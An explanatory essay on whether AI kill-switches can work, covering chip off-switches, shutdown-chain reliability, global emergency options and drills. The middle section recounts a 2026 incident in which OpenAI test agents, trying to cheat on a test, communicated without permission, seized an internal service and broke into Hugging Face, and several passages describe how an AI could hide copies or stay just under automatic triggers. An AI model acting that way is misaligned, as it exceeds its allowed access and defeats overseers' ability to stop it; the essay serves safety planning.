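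Some opposition is commercial. An industry analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* warns that chip makers will not welcome any security feature that affects AI performance. Giving up half a per cent of a chip's area for an off-switch is a small sacrifice, but a maker that did so alone could lose customers to competitors whose chips no outsider can turn off.

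American lawmakers have so far chosen to track chips instead of disabling them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that the bill's early wording would have had officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The draft adds a clause saying that nothing in the law directs the government to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch".

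A House committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, keeps the clause about kill switches but drops the proposed study. It also exempts chips inside the United States, where several of the leading AI companies train their models, so it would do little to contain an AI that one of those companies built.

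By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence legislation, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it had not yet become law. The bill would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories. One common way to track location is for a server at a known place to send the chip a signal and time its authenticated reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

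Even mandatory location checks have met resistance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they could make the chips less secure. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety campaign group, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would validate it.

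Nvidia has begun to require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software can report where a chip is but cannot turn it off, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

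### A convincing test

Testing an off-switch properly would require real chips, because a simulation can't fully show how a finished circuit responds to a laser or an ion beam. A manufacturer could make small AI chips in three versions, with 1, 100 and 10,000 security blocks. Independent laboratories would receive the complete design and hundreds of chips of each version, then try to run an AI model on the chips after the allowance had run out.

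The organisers would measure the cost of unlocking each chip, including the chips destroyed in the process. If the cost rose steeply with the number of blocks, the redundancy would be working. If 10,000 blocks cost little more to defeat than one, the laboratories would have found a flaw shared by all the blocks. The switch is good enough against an ordinary criminal if unlocking a chip costs more than buying an equivalent chip without one. Governments might pay far more, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to physical attacks by states among the problems that still need research.

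A separate team, including the most capable AI agents available, would have no physical access to the chips, but it would control all the software on the computers that held them and have a large collection of old licences. This would be the most relevant test for containing an AI. Even one successful calculation on an unlicensed chip would count as a failure.

The licensing authority needs testing too. Testers could spend several months applying for licences they shouldn't get, using fake companies and hijacked customer accounts. The authority would then refuse to renew a working data centre's licence without warning its operators, and record when the last chip stopped.

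The organisers should also run licensed chips for a year and count how many stop by mistake. Large training runs use thousands of chips together, and one failed chip can interrupt the whole run. If one chip in 100,000 stopped by mistake each day, a run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about every ten days, and its owners would soon want the off-switch removed.

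## Can a kill-switch be triggered in time and reach every copy?

Even if every off-switch in a data centre worked, somebody would still have to notice that an AI was dangerous, decide to stop it and deal with any copies elsewhere. In the best-documented incident so far, most of the problems arose in these steps.

### Six links in a chain

| Link | What it requires | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
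| Detect | People or monitors notice the danger while they can still stop the AI | Staff take the warning signs for an ordinary fault |
| Decide | A person or an automatic rule orders the stop | Staff wait for more evidence, or nobody knows who is in charge |
| Send | A genuine order reaches every switch | The AI controls the network that carries the order |
| Act | Each switch stops its machine | The switch broke long ago and nobody tested it |
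| Cover every copy | Every running or stored copy is within reach | A copy survives on a forgotten server or backup |
| Prevent restart | Nobody loads the AI again | The owner resumes work before fixing the problem |

Suppose each link works 95% of the time and the links fail independently. The chance that all six work is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

so the kill-switch would fail about one time in four. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work more than 99.1% of the time.

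One weak link can reduce the chain's reliability more than all the others combined. If people detected the danger only half the time, the chain would work about 39% of the time, and making the other five links perfect would raise that only to 50%.

Shared failures are less of a problem for a kill-switch than for layers of containment. A single working layer may be enough to hold an AI, but a kill-switch needs every link to work, so it is least reliable when the links fail at different times. If each of the six links works 95% of the time, the whole chain would work 70% of the time if no two links ever failed together, and 95% of the time if all six always failed together.

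Reaching every device is hard because there are so many. A switch that reaches 99.9% of a million devices misses a thousand. How much that matters depends on the kind of device. Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 11 Nvidia H100s, so a thousand missed H100s could run about 90 copies. A thousand missed phones with 8 gigabytes each could together hold fewer than ten copies, and would run them extremely slowly.

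If an AI had a complete copy on each of 1,000 devices, and the switch missed one device in a thousand at random, the chance of reaching every copy would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even this is too hopeful, because an AI that knew which devices the switch missed would put its copies there.

### Stops that engineers already use

The emergency stop on a factory machine deals with several of these links simply. Engineers wire the red button so that current flows through it while the machine runs, and pressing it interrupts the current. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops even if the button can no longer send the order. The button stays down until somebody releases it, and somebody must then restart the machine separately.

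Some machines are more dangerous if they lose power suddenly, so their emergency stop applies the brakes before cutting the power. An AI that ran a power grid would need a similar staged shutdown, and the extra seconds or minutes would also give it time to act.

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button too, mainly to protect firefighters. It has to disconnect the backup batteries as well as the mains, or the computers would keep running. People have sometimes pressed these buttons by accident and shut down a whole room of computers, so operators often cover them. Pressing the button does not erase the disks or affect copies in other buildings.

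Chemical plants offer a closer comparison, because nobody can see directly that a reaction is about to get out of control. One set of computers adjusts the temperature and pressure during normal operation. A separate safety controller, with its own sensors and valves, shuts the plant down if a reading passes a fixed limit. A guard device works in much the same way, but the AI it monitors might try to deceive it.

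Plants often use three sensors and shut down when any two agree. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of real dangers and wrongly reports danger in 1% of checks. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Rule for stopping | Real dangers missed | Checks that cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor on its own | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
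| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree before a shutdown causes fewer false alarms and misses fewer real dangers than relying on a single sensor. AI developers could apply the same rule to monitors, but three copies of the same monitoring model would tend to miss the same things.

In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the software. The security company FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident.

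Luckily for the plant, the attack set off the safeguard it was aimed at. A more careful attacker might have left the controllers looking normal but unable to respond. A safety system is harder to attack when it is separate from the main system, but it still needs defending.

An emergency stop can also break without any attacker, and nobody will notice until someone tests or needs it. If a switch breaks once every 20 years on average and staff test it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the switch is broken about 2.5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.2%. Factories can test their stops this often because restarting a machine is easy, but nobody would agree to test a worldwide kill-switch every month.

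### How long it took to stop OpenAI's agents

The table gives dates from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
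| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
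| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
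| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

These agents were not superintelligent. The main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models at the time. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to obstruct human reviewers. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would presumably have been harder to stop.

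Detection partly worked, since the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, but decision-making failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Those leading the response in early July also didn't understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in May.

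The last date in the table is the most worrying sign that a kill-switch could miss some copies. OpenAI owned the model and wanted to stop it, yet one version kept running for nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack. That version handled little traffic and was apparently overlooked. If a company can overlook a version of its own model, people searching for deliberately hidden copies in other countries will probably miss many more.

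Preventing a restart was also a problem. Agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed, and on 19 July agents running on a different model benefited from material that earlier agents had left behind. A thorough clean-up must therefore remove an AI's notes and tools as well as its weights.

OpenAI says its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor is an AI system that examines a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI had such monitors in July but wasn't using them on these tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack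 on Hugging Face* (2026) also questions whether chain-of-thought monitoring is an effective defence.

The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitor. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff saw real misbehaviour but decided it didn't justify stopping. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop if the alert counted as severe.

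An hour is fast by human standards and would have been fast enough to prevent some of the damage. On 11 July, the agents first managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after they first stole confidential data from the company. But within 26 minutes of that first theft, they had shared stolen passwords or similar credentials with one another. A superintelligence might do far more before anyone could be woken to respond.

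### False alarms and delay

A company could stop its AIs sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then stop them needlessly more often. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The more people depend on an AI, the more certain they will want to be that an alarm is real before stopping it. Suppose a real escape would cause a billion dollars of damage and needlessly pausing a test would cost a million. The company should pause the test if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real. If the AI also helps to run hospitals, and a needless stop would cost 100 million dollars, the threshold rises to about 9%.

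The formula doesn't include the option of waiting for more information. If the AI has a 5% chance of getting out of reach in any given hour, the risk over a 24-hour investigation is about 71%. It would be better to pause the AI first and investigate while it can do nothing, but that is only practical if people can reverse the pause, as with Guillotine's milder fail-safes.

A company could automate the decision to shut down the AI. An automatic stop can respond in milliseconds and doesn't depend on an operator who could be talked out of it. But somebody has to specify in advance exactly what should trigger it, and an AI that learned the rule could stay just short of triggering it.

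People can recognise dangers that an automatic rule doesn't cover, but they are slow, they may be asleep, and the AI can offer them an innocent explanation. OpenAI is moving towards a mix of human and automatic shutdown. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond quickly, and it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Reliable monitoring and fast shutdown are both necessary, since a fast switch doesn't help if the monitor misses the attack.

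A sensible division would let machines start a short pause but require people to approve a restart or anything destructive. The AI would then gain nothing by confusing or distracting the staff, because it would stay paused until they decided. This resembles a dead-man switch that applies to one suspect system instead of the whole world.

Governments are less prepared than companies to make such a decision. RAND's study of loss-of-control incidents found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, which is the situation worldwide switches are meant to handle.

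### When the AI is already everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do on short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It covers only options that one country could use alone and that might work globally. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better when people know where the AI is.

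#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field about tenfold, leaving 50 volts. Data centres may well have this protection by accident, while power lines are long and exposed. The pulse might therefore damage the public electricity supply more than the AI's chips.

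One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. He lists four conditions for this to make sense:

- The pulse damages enough of the equipment the AI depends on.
- The country has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
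- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

Nobody can check the first condition without setting off a real pulse. The third could easily fail if the AI had backups or shielded robots, because people would destroy their own power and communications while the AI could still recover. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions hold.

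#### Shutting down the internet

Turning off the internet might stop an AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating, but engineers built the internet to survive the loss of any one part. Vermeer considers three ways of shutting it down.

One option is to stop the largest networks from directing traffic. Most of their operators are probably outside the United States, and all the operators would have to act almost at once. The second is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, so this is politically easier. But other computers keep copies of the records, which would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so it needs the names far less than people do.

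The third option is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could still use satellites and private connections.

Shutting down the internet would harm banks, emergency services and power companies, and people would have to organise their response to the AI offline. Even a perfect shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. It would also block any kill signal sent over the internet, so the signal would have to go out by radio as well. Licensed chips would not need the signal, because they would stop once their licences ran out.

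#### AI programs that fight back

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the AI and delete it.

The hunters would have one advantage, because their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But a program able to beat a rogue AI might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous, and restrictions that kept the hunter under control could make it lose. The vermin present a similar difficulty, because people would want a kill-switch in them to clean up afterwards, and the rogue AI might find and use it.

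Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. He suggests using them first, then shutting down the internet, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. That order makes sense because the programs would need the internet to reach their targets.

In his summary, he calls existing tools "unlikely to offer reliable or effective solutions", but in his conclusion he says more cautiously that they may not provide them. The study is exploratory and assumes that a single country acts in a hurry. If countries had planned together, they could use many local switches at once, which would do much less damage than any of the three global options.

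### Finding the chips beforehand

To use local switches, people would have to know where the AI could run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments could find out. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposes a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Many of its measures would also help a kill-switch reach more copies.

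The United States and China would lead a coalition that did three things:

1. **Locate existing AI chips.** Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. **Track new chips.** This is easier, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them.
3. **Monitor how owners use the chips.** Inspectors would visit in person at first, and tamper-resistant circuits in the chips might later do some of the work.

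Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored building. They want to cover existing chips too, because unmonitored chips, like older chips without an off-switch, stay dangerous even as their share of the total shrinks. They also reject a voluntary system, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

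The limit of 16 chips suits the treaty better than it would suit a kill-switch. The treaty would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to do that many, so a small hidden group of chips isn't much use for training. Running a finished model takes far less computation. The same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for Llama 3.1, so an escaped AI of that size could run on a group of chips that nobody had to report.

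Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan focuses on training, and that controlling a dangerous AI that already exists would take more intrusive measures. For a kill-switch, governments would need a much lower limit or a switch in every AI chip. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years to stay as strict. This is one reason the treaty would restrict AI research as well as chips.

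Under the draft, the coalition's leading members would normally have to agree on any change, which could take months. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the members approved it. A kill-switch could work the same way, with one official able to order a pause and a larger group needed to extend it.

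No such coalition exists, and Scher and colleagues say there isn't yet the political will to create one. Parts of the plan would still help without a treaty. A country that kept a complete register of its large data centres and had a tested way to cut power to each could at least deal with copies on its own territory.

### Preventing a comeback

If a few copies survive, the outcome depends on how fast they can spread again compared with how fast people can find them. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each surviving copy makes before somebody removes it. If *R* is less than 1, the AI dies out. With 1,000 survivors and an *R* of 0.8, people would have to find about

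1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5,000

copies in all, including the original survivors. If *R* is above 1, the number of copies grows. At first the AI might double its numbers every day, in which case one survivor would become more than a million in 20 days.

Guarding the machines that could run the AI keeps *R* low, so people would need to secure the most useful ones before turning them back on. They might have to continue the shutdown longer than they would like, although every day without computers would increase the pressure to end it.

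### Drills that could measure each link

A company could start by testing its response on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous AI, such as a program that only reports that it is still running. One team would install copies throughout the company's systems, including on backups and rarely used servers. The staff who had to remove them would get no warning. Observers would time the monitoring, the decision and the search separately, because an overall time of six hours wouldn't show which step was slow.

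In an emergency, nobody knows how many copies there are. A method biologists use to count fish could help estimate the number. Two teams search independently and then compare what they found. Suppose one team finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second team found 48 of the first team's 80, or 60%. If its 60 copies are also 60% of all copies, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 92 different copies between them, so about eight are still missing.

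The estimate is too low if some copies are so well hidden that both teams miss them. A drill would show how far off it is, because the organisers would know the true number. They could check over the following months whether any copy was restored from an old backup.

Testing how well staff decide whether to trigger a kill-switch requires simulated alerts, some showing a dangerous AI and others a harmless fault. Staff would receive these at unpredictable times, and observers would record how long they took to decide and how often they were wrong. Some drills should include an AI that gives staff plausible reasons not to stop it. RAND recommends that AI developers set clear rules for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly.

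Governments also need practice, because officials may have to decide on a shutdown before they know whether they are fighting an AI or another country. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need, because it affected how other countries should respond. The officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack only after about a week of game time. RAND chose that delay rather than measuring it, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to connect its own agents with it.

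Many successful drills are needed to show that a kill-switch is reliable. A company that ran 100 drills without a failure could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 3%. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1%, it would need about 300 drills without a failure. Running that many is realistic for pausing a test inside one company, but not for a shutdown that affects whole countries.

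The stand-in program also doesn't resist removal. In a sealed test network, organisers could ask the most capable AI agents available to keep it running for as long as possible while people tried to remove it. They could repeat the test with each new generation of agents and plot how long the program survived. If people kept succeeding in removing it as the agents improved, a kill-switch for more capable AIs would look more plausible. If survival times rose from minutes to days over two or three generations, that would be a reason not to rely on one.
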